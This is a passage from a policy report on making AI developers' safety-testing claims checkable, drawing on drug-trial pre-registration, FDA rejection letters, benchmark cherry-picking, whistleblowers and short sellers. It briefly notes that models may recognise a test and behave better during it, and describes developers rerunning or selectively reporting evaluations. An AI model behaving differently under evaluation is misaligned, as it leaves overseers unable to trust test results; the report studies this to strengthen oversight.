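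Illinois allows a company to follow federal rules instead of state rules if the state finds them at least substantially equivalent and they require independent audits. The White House accord would not qualify in its present form because it is voluntary and has no standard for what an audit must cover.

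## Registering tests in advance and publishing every result

A company's report can mislead even if an auditor confirms that every number in it is correct, because the company may have run twenty tests and published only the best one. Medicine's main remedy is pre-registration, in which researchers publicly record, before a study begins, what they will measure and how they will judge success. Pre-registration works best when somebody also publishes the results that the company would rather leave out.

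### How true results can mislead

Drug makers have to choose the outcome a trial will be judged on before it starts, because a useless drug tested on 20 independent outcomes, each at the usual 5% significance level, has a 64% chance of looking effective on at least one. If a maker could report only that outcome, an auditor who checked the data and repeated the calculation would find no mistake.

A reader who knew about the other 19 outcomes could require each outcome to pass at the 0.25% level (5% divided by 20), which would reduce the chance of at least one false success to about 5%. Real outcomes often rise and fall together, so the uncorrected chance is below 64% in most trials. But the reader can't make any correction without knowing how many outcomes the maker tested.

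### Antidepressants in the journals and in the FDA's files

A drug maker can also keep whole trials out of journals, though it has to send the FDA the results of all its phase 2 and phase 3 trials. Erick Turner, a psychiatrist who had reviewed drugs for the FDA, and his colleagues used the agency's files to find what was missing from the journals. Their paper, *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008), traced 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients.

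| FDA's view of the result | Trials | Published in line with the FDA's view | Published as if positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

Of the 51 published trials, 48 (94%) looked positive, but by the FDA's analysis only 51% of all 74 trials were positive. The published results also made the drugs look 32% more effective than the full set did. The drugs still beat the placebo in the full set, so the published results exaggerated a real effect. Turner's team could not tell how often companies had withheld trials and how often journals had rejected them.

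Some negative trials were published as positive, which nobody could have discovered from the journals alone. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy*, which added 31 newer trials to Turner's 74, counted ten negative trials whose published versions left out unfavourable outcomes or swapped the main outcome with a secondary one.

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013. Journals had accurately reported 7 of the 15 trials that the FDA considered negative (47%), up from 11% for the older drugs. Six of the other eight were never published, including five trials of vilazodone. The remaining two, both of desvenlafaxine, had each failed, but one paper presented them together with a positive result. Journals and governments had begun to require registration in the meantime. Turner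 and colleagues think this played a major role in the improvement, but acknowledge that lawsuits and bad publicity might have brought much of it anyway.

### Heart trials before and after registration

A bigger change appeared in large heart trials. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 drug and dietary supplement trials that the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute funded. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, only 2 (8%) did. The US government opened its public trial registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000. Researchers registered all of the later trials before publishing them and none of the earlier ones.

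Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related outcome. If the researchers had been free to pick their main outcome after seeing the results, they could have reported about half of these trials as successes, close to the earlier rate.

This is an association, and the dates weaken it. Kaplan and Irvin list 18 of the 25 later trials as first funded before 2000, so the researchers can't have registered those trials before they began. Registration could still have fixed the main outcome before anyone saw the results. Kaplan and Irvin ruled out one rival explanation, that later trials more often compared drugs with existing treatments instead of placebos, because the share using placebos hardly changed (60% and 64%). But ordinary heart care also improved over these decades, which left new drugs less room to help. Very large trials in general also often fail.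 *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* found that only 33 of 120 favoured the treatment on the main outcome.

### A reporting law that the government rarely enforces

Since 2007, US law has required companies and universities to register most drug trials and post the results, normally within a year of the trial's end. Offenders risk fines of more than $10,000 a day. Nicholas DeVito and colleagues (2020) checked 4,209 trials whose results were due and found that 41% had reported on time and 64% had reported at all. Turner and colleagues wrote that the government could have charged more than $5 billion in fines by 2022 but had not collected them, and they blamed a lack of political will.

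Medical journals achieved more than the government with a simpler threat. In 2004 a group of leading editors announced they would publish only trials registered in advance, and the next year the registration rate rose 73% in five months. The editors could withhold publication, much as the FDA can withhold approval in premarket review, while the government had to pursue offenders one at a time. Even so, many journals that officially support the policy still publish trials registered late or not at all.

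### What companies left out of their rejection letters

When the FDA declines to approve a drug, it explains why in a "complete response letter" to the company. Until 2025 it generally kept these letters confidential unless it later approved the drug, so investors relied on the company's press release. In a 2015 BMJ paper, Peter Lurie and five other FDA officials compared 61 letters from 2008 to 2013 with the companies' press releases.

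FDA researchers divided the agency's rejection letters into 687 separate criticisms and found only 93 (14%) in the companies' press releases, according to Gaffney (2015), in *FDA Researchers Make Case for More Transparency When Drugs are Rejected*. Companies disclosed criticisms of safety (15%) and effectiveness (16%) hardly more often, though these matter more than faults in a factory's paperwork. The FDA asked for a new trial in 32 letters, and 19 companies mentioned the request. In seven letters, it reported higher death rates among patients who took the drug, and one company mentioned this. Companies issued no press release for 11 of the letters, according to Rapaport (2015), in *Public Rarely Knows Why FDA Rejects New Drugs*.

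Companies disclose even less when the FDA refuses to review an application because of its poor quality. *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* (Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) found that companies had disclosed 16 of 103 such refusals and 5% of the FDA's reasons.

In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 rejection letters. Wicks and Butler (2025) pointed out in *Radical Transparency or Radical Redundancy* that most were already public because the agency had later approved the drugs. That September the FDA released 89 more, about drugs it had not approved, and promised to publish new letters promptly. One of its stated reasons was to make companies give investors complete information.

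On December 31, 2025, after the FDA rejected Corcept Therapeutics' hormone drug relacorilant, the company's chief executive said it was "surprised and disappointed". The FDA then published its letter to Corcept, writing that it had warned the company "on several occasions" about its evidence and told it to "expect significant review issues". The shares, which had already lost about half their value on the rejection, fell another 16% (Choudhury, 2026, *Corcept shares tumble after FDA letter reveals warnings before drug rejection*). The executives may have been sincerely surprised, since they told an analyst that their regulatory advisers had recommended applying.

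Corcept had also announced, correctly, that the FDA acknowledged the success of its main trial. But the FDA had added that the result "likely overestimates the treatment effect", because only 45% of the patients had continued into the randomised part of the trial, according to Fierce Biotech's *Corcept submitted lead asset for approval despite FDA flagging risk*. A pension fund sued Corcept in February, according to Bloomberg Government's *Corcept Investor Sues Over High Cortisol Drug’s FDA Rejection* (2026).

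Publishing a regulator's letter can also make a company disclose more. In July 2026 the Swedish company Ascelia Pharma first disclosed only that the FDA wanted more clinical data and documentation on its MRI contrast agent. PharmaVoice reported that Ascelia gave a fuller account after the FDA posted its letter to the company. One group of radiologists had found no advantage in scans made with the product, and Ascelia had then shown the scans to new readers under a new procedure. The FDA thought this might have introduced bias. Ascelia replied that the new readers were independent and had not known the earlier results.

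The policy may not last. The FDA paused it in April 2026 after a law firm petitioned on behalf of an unnamed drug maker, and resumed it in July, according to Pharmaceutical Online's *An Incomplete Response*. Some of the July letters were so heavily redacted that whole sections were unreadable. *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026) reported that the agency appeared to have stopped again in November. But by December 2 it had posted that month's letters to Summit Therapeutics and Capricor Therapeutics, and *Watchdog Wednesday* (Hobbs, 2026) advised companies to write their press releases assuming that investors will soon see the letter.

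A dated public plan would make it much easier to settle disputes like the one between Capricor and the FDA. Capricor attributed the second rejection of its muscular dystrophy therapy to "clinical deficiencies". *FDA again turns back Capricor Duchenne cell therapy* (Wu, 2026) reports that the FDA accused the company of "serious data integrity violations", including changing the statistical plan after the fact. Capricor disputes the FDA's account, according to *A Letter That Never Arrived* (Corbit, 2026).

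AI companies still mostly write their own summaries of what testers find. When US government testers found flaws in OpenAI's and Anthropic's products in 2025, the public learned of them from the two companies. The US testing centre has since stopped publishing its reviews, so outsiders cannot repeat Lurie's comparison for AI.

### How an AI developer can choose its results

An AI developer has far more results to choose from than a drug company, because a test that takes hours is easy to repeat. It can also choose which benchmarks to report. If two equally good models are compared on twenty benchmarks, each will score higher on about ten by luck, and each developer can publish a chart showing only the ones its model won.

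The developer can also choose the settings, such as how many attempts the model gets. A model that solves a problem on 30% of its attempts will solve it at least once in ten attempts 97% of the time, and the developer could truthfully report either figure. In February 2025 an OpenAI employee complained that xAI had compared Grok 3 with OpenAI's o3-mini on a mathematics exam but left out the score o3-mini got when its most common answer in 64 attempts was counted. An xAI co-founder replied that OpenAI had published similarly misleading charts.

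In a test for dangerous abilities, the company may prefer to report the 30%, although a determined attacker would make more than one attempt.

Developers can also test many variants of a model and pick the one that scores best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examined this practice on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which users see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site let a few preferred developers test several variants privately and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 variants before it released Llama 4 in April 2025. In a simulation, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points, enough for a model to win about 64% of votes against an otherwise equal rival.

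How misleading this is depends on why the variants' scores differ. Part of the difference is luck. When the researchers submitted two identical copies of a model to the real site, the copies' scores were 17 points apart. New votes after release would correct that error. Some variants really are better at pleasing voters, and choosing one of those is ordinary product development, as long as the company then releases the same variant. Meta advertised the second-place score of an "experimental" Llama 4 variant tuned for conversation but released a different version for download, which later ranked 32nd.

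LMArena, which runs the ranking, disputed parts of the study and said any developer could test models privately. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticised. After the Llama 4 episode, LMArena changed its rules to make such results easier to reproduce. But LMArena, which began as a university project, became a business in 2025 and started selling evaluations to AI developers that September. It now has the same kind of conflict of interest as Europe's device certifiers, since some of the companies it ranks may also be its customers.

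### The dispute over FrontierMath

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems on which earlier models had scored no more than 2%. Epoch AI, which had built the benchmark with dozens of mathematicians, disclosed the same day that OpenAI had paid for it. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, and only a verbal agreement barred it from training on them. Some of the mathematicians had not known about OpenAI's role, and Epoch apologised for not being more open.

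No public evidence shows that OpenAI trained on the problems. The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it. That version was a different model from the one OpenAI had tested in December, and Epoch noted that OpenAI might also have used more computing power and a different set of problems. OpenAI's 25% score may therefore have been accurate for a system that customers could not buy.

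Epoch has since withheld some of the solutions from OpenAI, and it runs the benchmark itself on new models. This reduces the risk that a model has learned the answers, but a developer can still announce its own score first, under settings that nobody else can match.

### What system cards leave out

Readers would expect to find these settings in system cards. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared the cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests. These cards were among the most detailed of spring 2025, and each included useful details that the others lacked. All three were weak on examples of the test questions and on the conditions under which testers tried to draw out the model's abilities. Without those conditions, a reader can't tell whether a low score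 reflects a safe model or weak testing.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin et al., 2025) proposes the standard, which has 28 criteria in six categories, with examples of good reporting. Developers can use it as a checklist, and critics can use it to grade reports. It came out after the three cards, so the companies were not ignoring a standard they knew about.

Broader surveys found larger gaps. In December 2025 the *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which academic researchers compile, gave AI companies an average score of 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. The researchers had changed some of the criteria, and the score covers much besides safety tests, such as training data. Leon Staufer and colleagues (2026) looked at 30 AI agents, products that carry out tasks for users, and found that the developers of 25 had disclosed no internal safety results.

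Companies have replaced most of the products these surveys describe. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to report on catastrophic risks when they release a new model, and some reports have become very long, including Google's 217-page report on Gemini 4 Argon. A long report can still omit a test. STREAM doesn't prevent this, because a developer could describe each reported test perfectly and leave out one that went badly.

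### What would an AI company register?

A plan filed before testing would let readers notice a missing result. The examples in the table are illustrative.

| What the company files | Example | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Model and settings | The exact version, its tools and its filters | Testing several variants and reporting the best |
| Elicitation effort | 200 hours of specialists' time; ten attempts per question | Getting a low danger score by hardly trying |
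| Threshold | A score above 60% triggers extra safeguards | Moving the threshold after seeing the score |
| Stopping rule | One full run, repeated only after a technical failure | Rerunning the test until the result is welcome |
| Reporting | Every run, including abandoned ones | Leaving out the failures |

The stopping rule can greatly affect a model's chance of passing. Suppose a dangerous model has a 20% chance of passing a safety test by luck on each run. If the company can run the test up to five times and stop at the first pass, the chance rises to 67% (1 − 0.8⁵).

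Companies already publish some thresholds in advance in their safety frameworks, but a threshold is less binding if the company can decide later how to measure it. Anthropic wrote that AI had "not yet" sped up its research by a factor of 2, while one of its private indicators was at 1.97. Outsiders would have had less to dispute if Anthropic had registered one indicator and one way of calculating it.

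AI has no equivalent of ClinicalTrials.gov, and no frontier company is known to register its safety tests routinely. Companies could start with existing technology, such as the Open Science Framework, a free general registry that psychologists have used for years. A company worried that a public plan would reveal something dangerous could publish a digital fingerprint of the plan and release the text later. Anyone could then check that the company had not altered it.

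Backdating is a more serious problem. An AI company can run a benchmark overnight, see the score and register the plan in the morning, whereas a drug company can hardly run a secret trial on 1,000 patients before registering the official one. A registry for AI would therefore need someone who can compare the plans with the company's computer logs. The auditors that Illinois will require from 2028 could do this, provided that the logs are complete. Even a plan registered before the test would not help with models that recognise a test and behave better during it.

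Medicine's experience also suggests that companies that don't register their tests must be denied something they want. Governments could decline to buy a model whose tests were unregistered, and independent rankings could decline to list it. Either refusal would affect the company sooner than a fine that regulators don't collect.

### Would registration miss the surprises?

Many AI researchers would object that the most important discoveries come from unplanned tests. A tester who notices odd behaviour follows it up, often with an experiment they couldn't have described a week earlier. A company that spent its time on paperwork might find fewer dangers, especially when it releases a new model every few weeks.

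Registration allows this kind of exploration but requires the company to label it. Pfizer discovered the best-known effect of sildenafil, later sold as Viagra, while testing it for chest pain, and then ran new trials to confirm it. Biogen also found a promising pattern in data it had already collected on aducanumab, but won approval without first running another trial to check it. AI companies have less excuse for skipping this step, because they can often repeat an experiment on new questions within days. To limit paperwork, they could file one standing plan for all their models and publish only the changes.

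Exploration is also better at proving danger than safety. A tester who gets past a model's safeguards once has shown that they can fail, whether or not anyone registered the attempt. But if a company reports that testers found no way past them, the reader needs to know who tried, for how long and how many other attempts the company left out. Registration is therefore most useful for reassuring claims, which companies have the strongest reason to exaggerate.

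Requiring developers to publish every test run could discourage exploratory testing, because any session might produce damaging evidence for a lawsuit. A sensible rule might require developers to publish full results from registered tests, report the hours they spent on exploratory testing, and disclose any serious danger they found. The developer would still decide what counted as serious, so an auditor would need to see a sample of the unpublished exploratory results.

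## Employees, reporters and short sellers

A company's staff know which results it left out of its reports. At Theranos, Erika Cheung and Tyler Shultz took what they knew to regulators and the Wall Street Journal, and both suffered considerably for it. Public exposure often starts with people like them, who have no official duty to check the company's claims.

### Who exposes corporate fraud?

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examines who first exposed frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. The researchers started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits, kept those against companies with at least $750 million in assets, and dropped suits that judges had dismissed or companies had settled for small sums, which left 216 cases. For each case, they searched about 800 news articles to find who had started the exposure. For Enron, they credited the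 Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal, because its reporting came before the disclosures of Sherron Watkins, the executive usually called the Enron whistleblower.

Boards and managers brought 64 of the frauds to light themselves. Business Ethics (2010) lists who exposed the other 152:

| Who exposed the fraud | Share of the 152 cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers | 15% |
| Financial analysts | 14% |
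| Media | 13% |
| Industry regulators | 13% |
| Auditors | 11% |
| SEC | 7% |
| Clients or competitors | 5% |
| Shareholders | 3% |
| Law firms | 3% |

Auditors and the SEC, whose job includes finding such frauds, together exposed fewer than a fifth of them. Auditors had a good reason to keep quiet, since half of those who exposed a client lost the account within about a year, compared with around 15% of auditors whose client's fraud came out some other way. After Enron, new auditing standards made auditors more responsible for detecting fraud, and their share of exposures rose from 6% to 24%.

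Journalists have an incentive to expose fraud. Dyck et al. found that reporters who broke a fraud story were more likely than their colleagues to move to a better job. Bigger frauds make better stories, and when the researchers weighted each case by the fines and settlements that followed, the media's share of fraud detection nearly doubled to 24%. Frontier AI companies are big enough to attract plenty of reporters.

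All of these cases came to light, so they can't show how common undetected fraud is. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates this using the collapse of Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen. Andersen's clients, about a fifth of large listed companies, suddenly had new auditors and faced many suspicious reporters and investors. Suppose this scrutiny exposed old frauds at 3% of Andersen's former clients, while 1% of other companies were caught. If both groups had cheated equally often, then at most one fraud in three is detected in normal times. The real figures gave about the same answer, 33%, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. The paper also estimates that 10% of large listed companies commit securities fraud in any given year.

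The method works only if Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other auditors' clients. Surprisingly, earlier research on Andersen's audits supports this assumption. The estimate also varies with the definition of fraud, from 29% for frauds that auditors detected to 52% for frauds that led to SEC enforcement.

In the incentive model, a one-in-three chance of exposure makes cheating unprofitable only if the company would lose more than three times what it gained. These were also listed companies accused of breaking the law, and an AI company that merely calls a risk low on little evidence is probably much less likely to be exposed.

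### Paying employees to come forward

Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare but only 14% in other industries. Dyck and colleagues think money explains much of the gap. The US government pays for a large part of the country's healthcare, and under the False Claims Act a person who reports fraud against the government can receive 15% to 30% of the money the government recovers. The gap remained after the researchers allowed for other differences between industries. However, nurses and chemists may also be more willing to speak up because they can see patients being harmed.

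The whistleblower files a lawsuit on the government's behalf, and the court keeps it secret while the Justice Department investigates and decides whether to take it over. The company can owe three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each false claim. The whistleblower gets 15% to 25% of the proceeds if the department takes over the case, and 25% to 30% if the whistleblower has to continue alone. Successful whistleblowers in the study collected $46.7 million on average.

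Most employees can't expect anything like that. Of the whistleblowers the press named, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had lost important responsibilities. Employees stayed anonymous in 45% of the cases they exposed. Dyck and colleagues also found no sign that the legal protection Congress gave employees in 2002 had any effect, though their data ended only two years later. If rewards work and protection alone does not, that is a problem for AI, where lawmakers have mostly offered protection.

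### Ranbaxy

Dinesh Thakur received one of these awards. He managed research information as a director at Ranbaxy, an Indian maker of generic drugs. To sell a generic drug, a company needs data showing that the drug keeps its strength in storage and works like the original. In 2004 Thakur's manager asked him to check the company's data, according to Katherine Eban's 2013 account in Fortune. His team found invented or unsupported data for more than 200 products in over 40 countries. The manager presented the findings to a committee of the board and soon resigned. Thakur left the following spring, and in August 2005 he wrote to the FDA under a false name.

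Thakur filed his lawsuit in 2007. In 2008 the FDA stopped Ranbaxy from selling about 30 drugs in the US, and in 2009 the agency accused the company of falsifying test results, as Business Standard reported. Ranbaxy pleaded guilty to felony charges in May 2013 in what the Justice Department called the largest drug-safety settlement with a generic manufacturer, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Generic Drug Manufacturer Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty and Agrees to pay $500 Million*. In a statement quoted in the Associated Press's *Drug manufacturer agrees to $500 million penalty* (2013), Thakur said Ranbaxy knew of the problems and had left him "no choice" by failing to fix them.

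Thakur's award was based on only part of the $500 million, because the $150 million criminal fine and forfeiture did not count towards it. The other $350 million settled the civil claims, and the federal government's share was $231.8 million, according to RTTNews. Since the government had joined the case, Thakur could expect between 15% ($34.8 million) and 25% ($58 million) of that share. He received 21%, or $48.6 million. His lawyers, Stein Mitchell Muse & Cipollone, said that he would also get 21% of what participating states recovered, which could have added as much as $24.8 million.

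But nearly eight years passed between Thakur's first letter and the guilty plea, and an AI company could replace its model dozens of times in that period. In 2008 the family that controlled Ranbaxy sold its shares to the Japanese company Daiichi Sankyo for about $2.4 billion, without showing the buyer the findings the board had seen. In 2016 an arbitration tribunal ordered the sellers to pay back roughly $500 million, so they may have kept most of the money. The reward helped expose the fraud, but far too slowly to stop the owners from profiting from the sale.

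### Cassava and the short sellers

A short seller can make money much faster. They borrow a share, sell it for $100, for example, and buy it back later to return it to the lender. If the price has fallen to $60, they keep $40, minus fees. If it has risen to $200, they lose $100, and there is no limit to how much they could lose. Short sellers therefore have a strong incentive to find out which companies are exaggerating, and to publicize it once they have sold the borrowed shares. They can also profit from a false accusation if it pushes the price down and they buy the shares back before anyone disproves it.

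Cassava Sciences, a Texas biotech company, was developing simufilam, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. In August 2021 a lawyer representing scientists who had bet against Cassava's shares petitioned the FDA to halt the drug's trials. The petition alleged that images in several research papers showed signs of manipulation. Hoau-Yan Wang, a professor at the City University of New York who worked with Cassava on the drug, had co-written the papers. The shares lost nearly a third of their value in a day, before the FDA or anyone else had ruled on the images.

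The FDA denied the petition in February 2022. It said that a citizen petition, which any member of the public can file, was the wrong way to ask for an investigation, and that it had not decided whether the allegations were true. Compliance Week's *All Cassava Sciences articles* includes a piece arguing that such petitions can damage a company "regardless of innocence or guilt".

In 2024, the SEC accused Cassava of misleading investors about an earlier trial. The company had said that simufilam significantly improved patients' cognition, but the full data showed "no measurable cognitive improvement" in one kind of memory, according to Stocktwits' *Cassava Sciences Says DOJ Has Closed Probe Into Allegations*. Cassava agreed to pay $40 million without admitting or denying the charge. Simufilam then failed in two phase 3 trials with about 1,900 patients in total, and the company stopped developing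 it for Alzheimer's in 2025.

In the criminal case, prosecutors charged Wang in June 2024 with using false data to win government research grants. Compliance Week's *DOJ dismisses indictment against Cassava advisor amid legal flaws* reported that in October 2025, after jury selection, the Justice Department asked the judge to dismiss the case "in the interests of justice". The judge dismissed it and barred prosecutors from bringing it again. Wang's law firm, Dykema (2025), called the dismissal "a complete vindication". Reuters reported in February 2026 that the department had also closed its investigation of Cassava.

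The short sellers were right that Cassava's shares were overpriced and that the evidence for simufilam, which Cassava overstated, was weak. They did not establish that Wang had invented data. The dismissal of the criminal case against him does not prove that his data were genuine, but no criminal court found that he had invented them. The failed trials don't settle the question, because most Alzheimer's drugs fail, including those based on honest research. The SEC's charge about memory doesn't settle it either, because it concerned how Cassava had reported a clinical trial, not the laboratory images with which the petition had begun. Investors would have done well to take the petition as a reason to look harder at Cassava, but the evidence did not justify taking it as proof of fraud.

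### Why private companies mostly escape

Nobody could have made much money by shorting Theranos, because it was a private company. A private company's shares don't trade on an exchange, so they have no daily price and short sellers can rarely borrow them. The company can often forbid shareholders to sell without its consent, and it publishes no regular accounts for analysts to examine. In the study of listed companies, short sellers and analysts exposed 29% of the frauds that outsiders brought to light, but private companies largely avoid scrutiny from both groups.

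A short seller could bet against a listed company that owns part of a private AI developer, but the effect on the listed company's shares is usually too small to make the bet worthwhile. Suppose a scandal cuts the developer's value from $20 billion to $10 billion. A listed company that owns a tenth of it loses $1 billion. If the listed company is worth $500 billion, its shares should fall by 0.2%.

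Until recently, most of the specialised AI developers were protected from short sellers because they were private, though Google and Meta were not. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. OpenAI was preparing to do the same that September, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). While a company is private, its staff and the reporters they talk to have to do most of the checking of its claims.

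### What AI companies' staff may say

For years OpenAI gave departing employees a financial reason to stay silent. In May 2024 Vox reported that it asked them to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused, said the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat. The company said it had never taken back anyone's shares, and it released former staff from the promise.

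Two months later the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the SEC about OpenAI's agreements. They alleged that the agreements required staff to get the company's permission before giving confidential information to regulators, and to give up any reward for reporting. An SEC rule forbids companies, including private ones, to obstruct its informants in this way. OpenAI replied that its policies protected employees' right to make legally protected disclosures.

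An AI employee who is worried about a risk may have nothing illegal to report. Ordinary whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report violations of the law. Thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, most of them from OpenAI, pointed out in an open letter in June 2024 that many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

California's SB 53 partly fills this gap. Since January 2026 it has barred frontier developers from punishing employees who tell the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial" catastrophic danger, or that the company has broken the law's rules. Those rules include a ban on false safety statements, so the law protects employees who report such statements. Large developers must also give staff a way to report anonymously inside the company.

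SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. A salesperson who learned that a capability claim was false would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. SB 53 also does not protect an employee who goes to a reporter, and it pays no rewards.

New York left whistleblower protections out of its RAISE Act, so staff there depend on the state's general labour law. In the EU, the whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff, in some cases even if they go to the press, but it does not require rewards for whistleblowers.

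In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act with support from both parties. It would cover contractors, protect reports of AI dangers even when no law is broken, and prevent companies from making staff sign these rights away. An employee who won a case could get their job back with double the lost pay. Neither house had voted on the bill by the end of 2025. If Congress does not pass it by January 3, 2027, it lapses and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

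### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026. The Wall Street Journal broke the news, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026). Coxon had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. In posts on X that more than 100 million people saw, he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

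Coxon left Anthropic after four months. Staff must stay for six before they own any of their shares, so he left with none (Mills, 2026, in *Scoop*). That was probably a large sacrifice, which gives his warning more weight. He still owns shares in OpenAI, a rival, but he criticised both companies equally.

His warning is hard to use as a check on either company's claims because it is about what might happen later. Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of competitors, but he was worried that it would have to later. According to State of AI, he gave the Journal a dated forecast that events could be out of control by the end of 2027 in the most aggressive scenarios.

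Coxon also wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but admit to fear in private. If he is right, some AI companies' public statements make the danger look smaller than their leaders believe it is. But he named nobody and published no documents, so an outsider can't check this, whereas Shultz and Cheung could describe particular tests that had failed.

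Anthropic's alignment science lead, Evan Hubinger, publicly agreed with Coxon the next day and kept his job. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Hubinger also said Anthropic had no plan yet for the problem. According to State of AI, he considered the risk from current models low, which most headlines left out. His case suggests Anthropic's staff can discuss the general danger of AI quite freely, but it doesn't show what would happen to an employee who revealed that a particular test result was false. People who talk about the company's internal affairs still seem cautious. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, relied partly on three former employees and two other people whom she did not name.

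Reporters' incentives also favour a story like Coxon's. A young researcher who says that AI could kill everyone makes a much better headline than an engineer who says that a company ran a safety test on the wrong version of a model, even though the engineer's claim would be easier to verify. Publishers can have conflicts of interest too. News Corp, which owns the Wall Street Journal, has licensed its articles to OpenAI since 2024, in a deal the Journal valued at more than $250 million over five years. The deal won't necessarily stop the Journal from criticising OpenAI, since the paper published its investigation of Theranos even though Rupert Murdoch, then News Corp's executive chairman, had invested in the company.

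### What an employee loses by speaking

Suppose an employee owns $10 million of the company's shares and will receive another $5 million if they stay. They know a safety claim is false, and they think exposing it would cut the share price by 10%. If they speak publicly and lose their job, they lose $1 million on their shares and the $5 million still to come, for a total of $6 million. An anonymous tip to a reporter would cost them only $1 million, as long as nobody identified them. A law against retaliation could save the $5 million, but no such law makes up for the fall in the share price.

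A reward could cover an employee's expected loss of $6 million, but if the employee thinks they have a 20% chance of winning one, it would have to be worth $30 million. The SEC pays informants between 10% and 30% of what it collects when the penalties exceed $1 million. To pay $30 million, the SEC would have to collect at least $100 million, and the false safety claim would have to break securities law. If California paid 30% of the largest fine under SB 53, the employee would receive $300,000.

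An employee could receive more under the False Claims Act if the company had deceived a government customer. Suppose an agency paid $50 million for a model because the company falsely certified that the model had a safeguard. A court could award up to three times the loss, or $150 million, and the employee might receive between $22.5 million and $37.5 million of that. But AI companies make most of their safety claims to the public, and the Act doesn't cover those.

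This calculation leaves out motives other than money. Many people work on AI safety because they think the danger is real, and some of them would give up the money, as Coxon did. Others may stay silent even without shares, out of loyalty to colleagues or because they think a rival would behave worse. Still, a company that pays its safety staff mostly in shares gives the people best placed to contradict it a financial reason to stay silent. Mills points out that other researchers who resigned over safety had been in their jobs for years and had presumably already received their shares.

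### What changes when the shares are listed

A listing makes it easier for staff to reduce this conflict by selling their shares, though they usually have to wait for the end of a lockup, a period after the listing when insiders may not sell. Selling shares because they know about a hidden problem, and then exposing it, could be insider trading. An employee who sells steadily under a plan made in advance will have less to lose if they later discover a problem.

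A stock listing also lets short sellers bet against a developer. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, and they opened at $111.50 on November 19 (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). Five days later they were below the offer price (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*). Investing.com soon ran the headline *Anthropic short interest climbs as IPO lockup expiry nears*. Short interest is the number of shares that short sellers have borrowed and sold. It can rise simply because traders expect staff to sell when a lockup ends, so the increase doesn't show that anyone doubts Anthropic's claims.

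Short sellers are likely to examine claims about revenue and capabilities, since a product that works less well than advertised should earn less. They may gain little from examining many safety claims. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion says that it thoroughly tested whether a model could help with biological weapons, and a short seller discovers that it did not. Customers who use the model to write software may not care. If investors expected fines and lost sales of $3 billion, the shares would fall by 0.3%, and a short seller who had bet $100 million would make $300,000, which might not even cover the research costs. A 0.3% fall would also be hard to distinguish from the share price's other movements. On November 24, Anthropic's shares fell by as much as 13%, and the cause was not immediately clear, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026).

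Exposing a misstatement could even raise the developer's share price. A short seller who had discovered that Anthropic understated how much its research was speeding up could have lost money by publishing, because investors might well have welcomed the news.

A short seller can profit from exposing a false safety claim if the company's revenue depends on safety. Hospitals and banks might have bought the model because of a promised safeguard, or the government might suspend it, as happened in effect to two of Anthropic's models in June 2026. If exposure had a 10% chance of leading to a suspension that would cut the company's value by a fifth, the shares should fall by about 2%, and the same $100 million bet would earn $2 million. Large fines for false safety claims would both increase the company's loss from exposure and give short sellers a reason to look for evidence.

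## Fraud and consumer-protection law

In the US, investors, customers and governments can sue an AI company over a false statement under the same laws they would use against a drug maker. They have to prove different things depending on whom the company misled, how it phrased the claim, and whether the claim appeared in a prospectus, the disclosure document a company must give investors before it sells shares to the public.

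### What an investor must prove

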